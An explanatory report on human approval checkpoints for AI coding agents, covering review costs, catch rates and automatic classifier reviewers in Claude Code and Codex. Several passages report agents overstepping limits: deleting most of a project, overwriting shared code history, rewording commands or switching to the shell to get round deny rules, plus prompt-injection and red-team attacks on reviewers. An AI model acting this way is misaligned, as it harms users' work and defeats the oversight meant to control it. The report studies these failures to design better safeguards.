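# Human approval checkpoints in automated workflows: what they cost and what they catch

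## What an approval checkpoint is and how to measure it

An approval checkpoint is a point where an automated process waits for a person to allow or refuse the next step. Banks place checkpoints before large payments, hospitals before risky drug orders, and software companies before changes to the systems their customers use. Checkpoints are also a common safeguard on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools such as a command line, reads the result and continues. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them had runtime approval, a request for consent while the agent works.

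One ordinary example is in Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. A programmer asks the agent to fix a bug. The agent edits a file, then tries to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. In manual mode, a box appears with the command, the description "Run the test suite" and the line "This command requires approval". According to Anthropic's documentation, the programmer can answer yes, yes with no further questions about commands of this form, yes with a switch to an automatic reviewer, or no. The command does not run before the programmer answers.

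Running a test suite is nearly always harmless, and the programmer nearly always approves it. The checkpoint exists for the rare command that would delete the wrong folder or publish a password. It briefly interrupts the programmer many times a day, but may go a whole year without preventing serious harm. Judging whether it is worth the interruptions takes some definitions and some arithmetic, because nobody can tell from watching a few approvals.

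### Stops, vetoes and later review

A programmer can write three kinds of rules into Claude Code's settings. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule creates a checkpoint by showing the box described above, and a deny rule blocks the command. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule.

A hard stop is a block that the person at the checkpoint cannot click past. A soft stop is a warning that the person can override. Both terms are common in medical software. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, describe a soft stop as an alert that usually needs only an acknowledgment, and a hard stop as one that halts a dangerous order unless the doctor takes some significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. *Implementation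 of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard-stop" more broadly, for any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on. By that definition, the `npm test` box would be a hard stop. The narrower sense is more useful for measurement, because when a tired person can dismiss a box with one key, the protection it gives depends on how carefully that person reads it.

A hard stop, which a person cannot click past, can still fail to block an action if the agent phrases the command differently. In Claude Code, for example, a deny rule for commands that begin with `git push` (which sends code to a shared server) does not match the same push written as `git -C . push`.

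The timing of a checkpoint matters as much as its firmness. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the scale and criticizes it for implying that more automation must mean less human control. People often lump three of its levels together as "human oversight". At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human. If the person is away, the work stops at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6. At level 7 the action has already happened and the reviewer can only undo it, which works for an edited file but not for a leaked password. Shneiderman's examples of processes that cannot wait for a person include airbags and pacemakers.

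### What a checkpoint costs

Most visibly, a checkpoint takes up the reviewer's time. It also holds up the workflow until someone answers, so an agent that reaches a checkpoint at midnight may sit idle until morning. Wang and colleagues point out that a single request to rework a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work. Experiments have measured how such interruptions affect people's work. Reviewers also sometimes refuse a good action, and someone then has to find another way to get the result or give it up.

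Waiting is the hardest of these to guess, because it does not grow in step with the workload. Suppose that one person reviews requests from a group of agents, that a review takes one minute on average, and that requests arrive at random. The reviewer can handle 60 an hour. At 30 requests an hour, the average request waits one minute before the reviewer reaches it. At 48 an hour it waits 4 minutes, at 54 it waits 9, and at 57 it waits 19. At 99% of capacity the average wait is 99 minutes. If ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, the rule is:

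mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × mean review time

Waits grow as a reviewer gets busier because idle minutes can't be saved for later. When four requests arrive together, the last one waits for the other three, and the reviewer needs spare time later in the hour to clear the queue. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has very little. Some requests also wait much longer than the average. At 95% load, about one request in five waits more than half an hour, compared with about two in a thousand at 80%. At full load or above, the queue grows without limit.

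This is the M/M/1 queue, the basic model of queueing theory. According to the lecture notes *The M/M/1 system*, real queues are never this simple, but the model keeps most of their essential features. Agents' requests probably wait longer than in the model, because agents tend to send them in bursts. A standard approximation multiplies the wait by (a² + s²)/2, where a is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean, and s is the same ratio for review times. In the M/M/1 model, both equal 1. If bursts raise a to 2, the wait at 48 requests an hour rises from 4 minutes to 10.

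A more worrying departure from the model is that human reviewers can clear a backlog by checking each item less carefully. The queue then stays short, but reviewers miss more harmful actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a deliberately difficult set of 125 agent actions, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when 64% of all actions were sent to the reviewer, and 57% got through when every action was sent. Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows what fatigue would imply if it took this form, not how fast real reviewers tire.

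*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends a limit on each reviewer's workload. It advises organizations to track how long requests have been in the queue, how many are approved per hour and how long a reviewer spends on each one. Once requests exceed the limit, the organization has to slow the agents, pause the less urgent ones or add reviewers.

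### Why an approval rate proves so little

Three numbers describe how well a checkpoint works. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the checkpoint stops, and the false block rate is the share of harmless requests that it stops. The approval rate, the share of requests that people allow, is much easier to obtain than any of these, because the software can log it automatically. It follows from the other three:

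approval rate = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false block rate) + base rate × (1 − catch rate)

The approval rate in a log doesn't show how many harmful actions a reviewer stops. If 300 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 300 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 300 requests at random without reading any also approves 97%, but stops only about 9 harmful actions and blocks about 291 good ones. A third reviewer, who reads with some care, stops half of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 150 harmless ones, also approves 97%.

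Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, and Anthropic has other evidence for it, but the rate alone does not establish rubber-stamping, which means approving something without examining it. If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful user would approve even more than 97% of them. Refusals are ambiguous too, since a programmer may refuse a harmless command because it is the wrong one for the job.

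Interpreting an approval rate requires knowing the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. The catch rate, the share of harmful requests that people refuse, can't exceed the share of all requests refused divided by the base rate. If 10% of requests were harmful and people approved 97% of all requests, they would stop at most 30% of the harmful ones, however carefully they read. The override rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss to go ahead, is also hard to interpret alone, because a high rate may mean that people are careless or that the warnings are useless.

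The base rate of risky actions depends partly on who labels them. Turan had three AI personas, standing in for human reviewers, label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45, which puts the base rate at 30% or 64%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.52. Turan picked mostly hard cases, and human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did. Still, a catch rate means little without a written definition of what counts as harmful.

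### What each kind of evidence can show

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant a known bad item among the requests and record whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic ran such a test on paid testers by swapping one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage. Reid and colleagues add a variant in which reviewers first settle the right answers to old cases with ample time, and the organization then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

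Waiting for harmful requests to occur naturally is rarely practical. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a programmer who answers 200 prompts a day meets a harmful one about every 50 working days. Planting harmful items avoids the wait, but the results have limits. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted items, the true catch rate could plausibly lie between 27% and 73%. The result also applies only to the kind of item planted, since someone who spots an order to wipe a disk may miss a subtly wrong database query. Reviewers who expect tests may also read more closely than usual. The tester also needs items known to be harmless to measure the false block rate.

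A randomized trial assigns tasks by chance to work with or without the checkpoint and compares the outcomes, so it can show what the checkpoint causes, including effects on speed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that such comparisons must measure both the time taken and the errors left in the finished work, with an auditor who does not know which group produced it. Trials measure average effects, which reveal little about individual tasks. Lijo reanalyzed a trial by the AI evaluator METR in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools, and found the data compatible with the tools having helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. Trials also need to be large to detect changes in rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a checkpoint cuts harmful actions from 10 to 5 per 100,000 requests, a trial needs about 470,000 requests in each group, and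 more if a handful of people produce most of them.

Correlations take less work to obtain because the records already exist, but they are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of work by another agent, Devin. Reviewers might have grown careless or learned that the code was good. The effort they put into comments fits carelessness better than earned trust alone, but only an independent count of the defects they let through could determine why approval rates rose.

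Incident reports show how checkpoints fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, so no one was checking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. These details are valuable to designers, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a reviewer stops a bad command, and nobody counts the uneventful approvals. Reid and colleagues note that public databases also miss most of the failures that companies discover internally and have reasons to keep quiet.

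### The cost of one harmful action stopped

With a base rate and a catch rate in hand, even rough ones, the price of a checkpoint takes one line:

cost per harmful action stopped = cost per request / (base rate × catch rate)

If a review takes 10 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, each review costs about 28 cents. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, the reviewer has to check 20,000 requests on average to stop one harmful action, which takes about 56 hours and costs about $5,600.

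That covers only the cost of reviewing. The other costs go into the numerator, where the cost of a false block is multiplied by the false block rate and by the share of requests that are harmless. The figures below are again assumptions, chosen to show relative size.

| Cost | Assumption | Per request | Per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | 10 seconds at $100 an hour | $0.28 | $5,600 |
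| False blocks | 1% of harmless requests refused, 5 minutes of a person's work lost each time | $0.08 | $1,700 |
| Delay | Agent idle for 2 minutes, at $6 an hour | $0.20 | $4,000 |
| Interruption | 1 minute for the reviewer to get back into other work | $1.67 | $33,300 |
| Total | | $2.23 | $44,600 |

Interruption is by far the largest burden in this example, though logs of review times don't record it. Reviewers who handle requests in batches avoid most of it, but the requests wait longer. False blocks seem minor, but at these rates the reviewer refuses 200 good actions for every harmful one stopped, and people who see that ratio may well start to approve everything.

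The checkpoint saves money if the average harmful action it stops would have cost more than stopping it did. If the typical harm is a day of lost work worth $1,000, the reviewing time alone costs more than the harm. If the harm is a ruined customer database that costs $100,000 to restore, the checkpoint saves money even after counting the cost of interruptions. At $20,000, the result depends on whether the interruption cost is real, so that cost is worth measuring.

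Lijo makes the same comparison starting from the time a faster way of working saves. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Removing the checkpoint in the example saves 10 seconds per request but lets through one extra harmful action per 20,000 requests, so the break-even point is again 56 hours per harmful action.

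The catch rate in these sums depends on how long the reviewer looks and how hard the error is to find. Lijo models checking as a search, where the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ) and κ is the average time needed to find an error. Catching half of the harmful requests in 10 seconds implies that κ is about 14 seconds, which is plausible for an obviously dangerous command. If the danger is inside a script and takes five minutes to find on average, a 10-second look catches about 3%, and the reviewing cost per harmful action stopped rises from $5,600 to about $85,000. A clearer prompt can therefore help more than a more conscientious reviewer.

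In the same model, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below κ divided by the difference between the time lost to a missed error and the time needed to repair a caught one. If κ is 5 minutes, a missed error loses 600 minutes and a repair takes 10, this threshold is about 0.85%. An agent whose error rate falls below the threshold no longer needs checking, but someone has to show that it has fallen that far. Lijo calculates that this takes about three divided by the threshold in consecutive clean checks, or 352 in this case. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one request in 10,000 is harmful would take about 30,000 thorough, clean checks.

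So far this section has treated each request as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the possibility that an unreviewed mistake spoils later actions. Without that effect, its rule is to review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed one, h, exceeds the cost of reviewing it, c, and otherwise to review none. With the effect, partial review can be best even when h is smaller than c, and the ideal share of actions to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), where β measures how strongly errors spread. For β = 1.5 and h = 0.3c, that share is 78%, so a person should review about one action in five. The calculation treats every reviewed action as safe (a catch rate of 1), and a lower catch rate weakens the case for review.

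Which actions the reviewer sees matters even more than how many. Suppose an automatic filter sends 1% of actions to the reviewer, including 90% of the harmful ones. The base rate at the checkpoint rises from 0.01% to 0.9%. If each review still takes 10 seconds and the reviewer still catches half of the harmful actions they see, the reviewing cost per harmful action stopped falls from $5,600 to about $62. However, the filter lets the other 10% of harmful actions through without review.

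## Permission prompts in coding agents

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both use a second AI model to filter an agent's actions. This model takes the person's place for nearly all requests, whereas the filter in the last example passed suspicious actions to a person. It blocks whatever looks dangerous, and the user usually gets a question only when the agent can't find another way to do the job. Both companies argue that this is safer than asking the user, because users no longer read most of the prompts. Anthropic tested the argument on more than a thousand people, and the result provides a measured catch rate for the cost formula.

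### What triggers a prompt

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. It can read files and search the project without approval. A user who tires of approving edits can switch to a mode that automatically accepts them inside the working folder, along with a few common commands such as `mv` (move a file) and `rm` (delete one). Another mode, bypass permissions, skips nearly all prompts. Deny rules still apply in every mode.

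In Codex, whether the agent must ask depends more on where the action takes place. OpenAI describes two layers of control, a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can touch and an approval policy that sets when Codex must ask. In the usual setup, the agent can read files, edit inside the project folder and run local commands without asking. It needs approval to contact a website, change a file elsewhere or run a command outside the sandbox. OpenAI also offers "full access", which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

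The same job can therefore produce very different numbers of prompts. If an agent edits 30 files in a project, Claude Code's manual mode can prompt the user 30 times and Codex not at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 public reports of trouble with agents and files, found that 42% of the cases with a known scope involved harm outside the project folder. In the other 58%, the harm stayed inside the folder, which Codex leaves exposed by letting the agent write there freely. Agents with such access have overwritten credential files and discarded work that the user had not yet saved to version control, which records earlier versions of code.

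### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the automatic reviewer as a preview for Team customers. The reviewer became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and later for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system decides which actions to allow. Actions run immediately if they change nothing, match a narrow allow rule, or edit files inside the project, where the user can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. All other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tool output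 to keep out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file.

The classifier works in two passes. In the first it gives a bare yes or no and errs toward blocking. Actions that it flags get a second pass, in which it reasons in writing before deciding. In March 2026 Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Harmful actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
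|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cuts false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it raises the share of real harmful actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted this because a classifier that blocked one action in twelve would constantly interrupt long tasks. A false block also causes little disruption in auto mode, because the agent receives a reason for the refusal and usually finds another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

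In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review and merging), and the agent overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier identifies the overwriting as destructive but treats the vague instruction as permission.

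OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a narrower version for Codex, in which a separate Codex agent reviews only requests that would otherwise have needed the user's approval. The sandbox stays in place. The reviewer reads tool output and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. When Anthropic tried including such material, its classifier did worse on cases where the agent exceeded its instructions. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

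Having an agent review actions can save the user most of the time spent on permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the other 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped for the user after the other 3. At 10 seconds per prompt, answering all 720 would take the user two hours, while answering 3 would take half a minute.

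These approval rates don't measure the catch rate, so Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on synthetic cases. It stopped 90.3% of the cases in which the agent went beyond its instructions. This may not be comparable to the 83% that Anthropic's classifier stopped in its 52 real cases, because synthetic cases may be easier; the same classifier stopped 94.3% of its synthetic leaks. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sometimes misled the reviewer into approving a command. They don't consider the reviewer protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it sees nothing that happens inside the sandbox.

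With an automatic reviewer, apart from commands the user has marked with an ask rule, most requests that still reach the user are ones the model refused. The user can correct a false block but never sees a harmful action that the model allowed. The protection lost depends on how many of those harmful actions the user would have caught.

### One swapped prompt

For the planted test described earlier, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior the study measured. The dangerous command appeared partway through each session, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

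The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
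| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, perhaps because some looked more innocent than others. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even at 11%, a person who reviewed everything after the classifier would add little. In the study, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

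Catch rates also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up, and experiments on repeated warnings support it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, the late group may include a larger share of testers who clicked quickly from the start.

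### How far the result carries

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the folder, and they might reasonably have assumed that a study environment contained nothing worth protecting. Programmers do take the setting into account. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

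Programmers guarding their own work would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though nobody has measured how many more. Even if they caught four times as many as the testers did, they would stop 54%, still far fewer than the classifier's 89%.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used commands whose danger was plain from the text. A classifier with more than twenty written rules about destructive and insecure actions should do well on those. The 52 real cases are a harder test, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier most often missed these cases by misreading what the user had authorized, which users themselves would know. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action. The finding that people catch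 only 5% of the classifier's misses therefore applies to plainly dangerous commands, and the 5% figure may be much too low for commands that are dangerous only because the user never asked for them.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March, after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it for two weeks with synthetic cases. The main change was to give the classifier more information about the code it was protecting. Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this rate does not directly measure how often the classifier misses in ordinary use, since the attacks were much more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

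A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Most of Anthropic's success comes from the models rather than the classifier, since attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the classifier off and all permissions bypassed. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the result.

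The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack that might still work, in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to download model files before running the tests, and the download command steals the user's data. A careful person might approve that command too, since it looks like ordinary setup.

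### The price of a catch

The earlier cost example assumed a reviewer who stops half of the harmful requests. The measured rates make each catch far more expensive. With the other assumptions unchanged (28 cents per check, one harmful request in 10,000), a catch rate of 13.6% gives:

$0.278 / (0.0001 × 0.136) ≈ $20,400 per harmful action stopped

Reviewing time costs about $55,600 per catch at the 5% catch rate that testers managed after 50 prompts, which is ten times the $5,600 in the earlier example. If the prompts also cause the delays, interruptions and false blocks assumed in that example, each catch costs about $164,000 at the 13.6% rate. Preventing the loss of the database that cost $100,000 to restore would still justify the reviewing time, but no longer the full cost of the checkpoint.

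The 10 seconds per check is an assumption, and people who click through prompts take less time. At two seconds per prompt, the cost of reviewing falls to about $4,100 per catch. This doesn't justify clicking faster, because even a quick glance breaks a programmer's concentration, and in the earlier example the interruption cost six times as much as the reviewing.

For each additional harmful action stopped, adding a person to the classifier costs much more than using the person alone. Only 6 in 1,053 harmful commands get past the classifier and are then refused by a tester. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the person would have to review about 1.75 million requests to stop one more harmful action, which would take nearly 4,900 hours and cost about $490,000.

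The classifier's mistakes are minor by comparison. Based on its 0.4% false block rate on real traffic and its 89% catch rate in the study, it makes about 45 false blocks for each harmful action it stops, and most require only a single retry by the agent. Users in manual mode refuse 3% of prompts, so if they catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, they refuse about 2,200 requests for each harmful action they stop. Those refusals do very little for safety, though many serve other purposes.

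All these costs depend on the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in 100 were harmful, the cost of reviewing time would fall to about $204 per harmful request caught, even at a tester's 13.6% catch rate.

### Allow rules and bypass mode

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes a course of action before it changes any source files. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to decisions that are infrequent and concern the work itself. However, users also choose "No, keep planning" to ask for changes, so many rejections are probably ordinary editing, and the 39% figure doesn't measure how often plan approval catches something harmful.

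Many users have responded to frequent prompts by turning them off for some commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permits every command that starts with `python`. That rule is broader than it looks because Python is a full programming language, so an agent can write a script that deletes files or uploads passwords and then run it without a prompt. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

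OpenAI found that its own staff also set broad allow rules. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with `python`, and one had permanently approved a command that starts a new copy of Codex with its protections off. Claude Code's auto mode disables the broadest allow rules because commands that match them would otherwise skip the classifier. For Codex, OpenAI recommends rules for specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

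A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If harmful commands are spread evenly over sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts, reviewers who stop 13.6% of the harmful requests they see stop only about 10% of all harmful requests, and allow rules reduce that share further.

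One file-damage report in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. About one user in ten discovered the damage only later. A prompt is most valuable when the loss would be permanent, because a later review can't bring the files back.

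An agent can get past a rule by rewording a command, as in the earlier `git push` example, or by switching to a different tool. The study found 77 reports in which the agent used the shell to get around a restriction on its built-in tools, for example by printing a file with `cat` after the program had refused to open it. In 52 reports, a filter on command text failed to recognize what the command would do. A model that judges a command's probable effect has an advantage over such a filter, as does a person who understands the command.

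The study also presents an alternative, an experimental file system called YoloFS that makes most mistakes reversible. It holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and asks for permission when the agent tries to reach sensitive files. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer prompts to answer. Such a system can't undo the leak of a password, so it still has to ask permission before some actions.

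### What happens in real sessions

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use supports the result of its experiment but is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Unrequested harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

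Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand. Users who follow this advice do their riskiest work in manual mode, and mistakes in that work are more likely to be severe. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rates of serious harm across all sessions would be equal. The comparison provides no evidence that auto mode makes serious harm more common, but it doesn't establish that auto mode prevents more than half of it.

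Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. However, people with a lot of routine code to produce have the most reason to turn auto mode on, and a count of pull requests ignores their size and quality. The figure still allows a rough check on the cost of prompts. If prompts caused the entire difference, they would reduce a programmer's output by a fifth. At $100 an hour, that is $160 in an eight-hour day, or 80 cents for each of 200 prompts. This is less than the $2.23 in the earlier table but nearly three times the cost of the reviewing time. At a 13.6% catch rate, it comes to about $59,000 per harmful action stopped.

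The gain from fewer prompts is easiest to see on long tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for review. With manual prompts, the agent would have stopped at the first one that needed an answer.

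Experienced users were already relying more on automatic approval before auto mode existed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had shifted from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

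That is a reasonable account of how they steer the agent, but a weaker account of safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger is not among the five most common reasons that Anthropic lists. Watching also fails against fast actions, since a deletion can finish before anyone reads the command. It also requires someone to be there, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

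Agents can also stop on their own to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied a separate collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. Because the result varies between samples, an agent's own questions are an unreliable substitute for a checkpoint.

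Most actions would do little harm if nobody reviewed them. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made by other companies' software built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context. If it is close, a checkpoint for only irreversible actions would stop an agent about 8 times in every 1,000 actions.

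### What programmers say about their own approvals

Unlike company logs, surveys can show who approves requests without reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

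Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved permission prompts for some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy involvement with agents might still explain it in ways the survey missed, so the results don't show that hearing about accidents makes people careless, but they do suggest that a warning campaign would be a poor remedy.

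The developers who gave their agents the most freedom also tended to review permission requests least closely, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. But respondents who inspected the line-by-line changes in the agent's code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review.

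When Salerno and colleagues asked more directly how people handle permission requests, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

If nearly half of users read every prompt carefully, they should catch far more than 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers were probably less careful than these practitioners, and the practitioners probably overestimate their own attention, each to some degree. The surveys relied on volunteers and on memory, and people seldom notice what they have failed to read. Wu and colleagues also discarded most of their 583 submissions, many because the respondents had finished implausibly fast.

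In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. More than half said they would never let an agent run commands with full administrator rights, while almost none worried about giving it permission to read. These answers suggest that people could do better with a short list of consequential prompts than with the long, mixed list they now get, but the survey did not measure how many harmful actions they would catch.

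### High-stakes changes

Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It had already written in its account of the March tests that, for such changes, auto mode was no replacement for careful human review, and arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checked every action. This advice depends on people catching dangerous commands, but in one study they missed 86% of them. Even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts, the testers missed about 83%.

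The advice makes sense only if a person who has chosen to supervise one risky job behaves very differently from a tester clicking through a long session. This is plausible, because someone about to change a live database knows what is at stake and what the change should look like, and has fewer prompts to answer. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production systems. Nobody has yet tested supervisors in sessions like these by planting dangerous commands, so how many they would catch is unknown.

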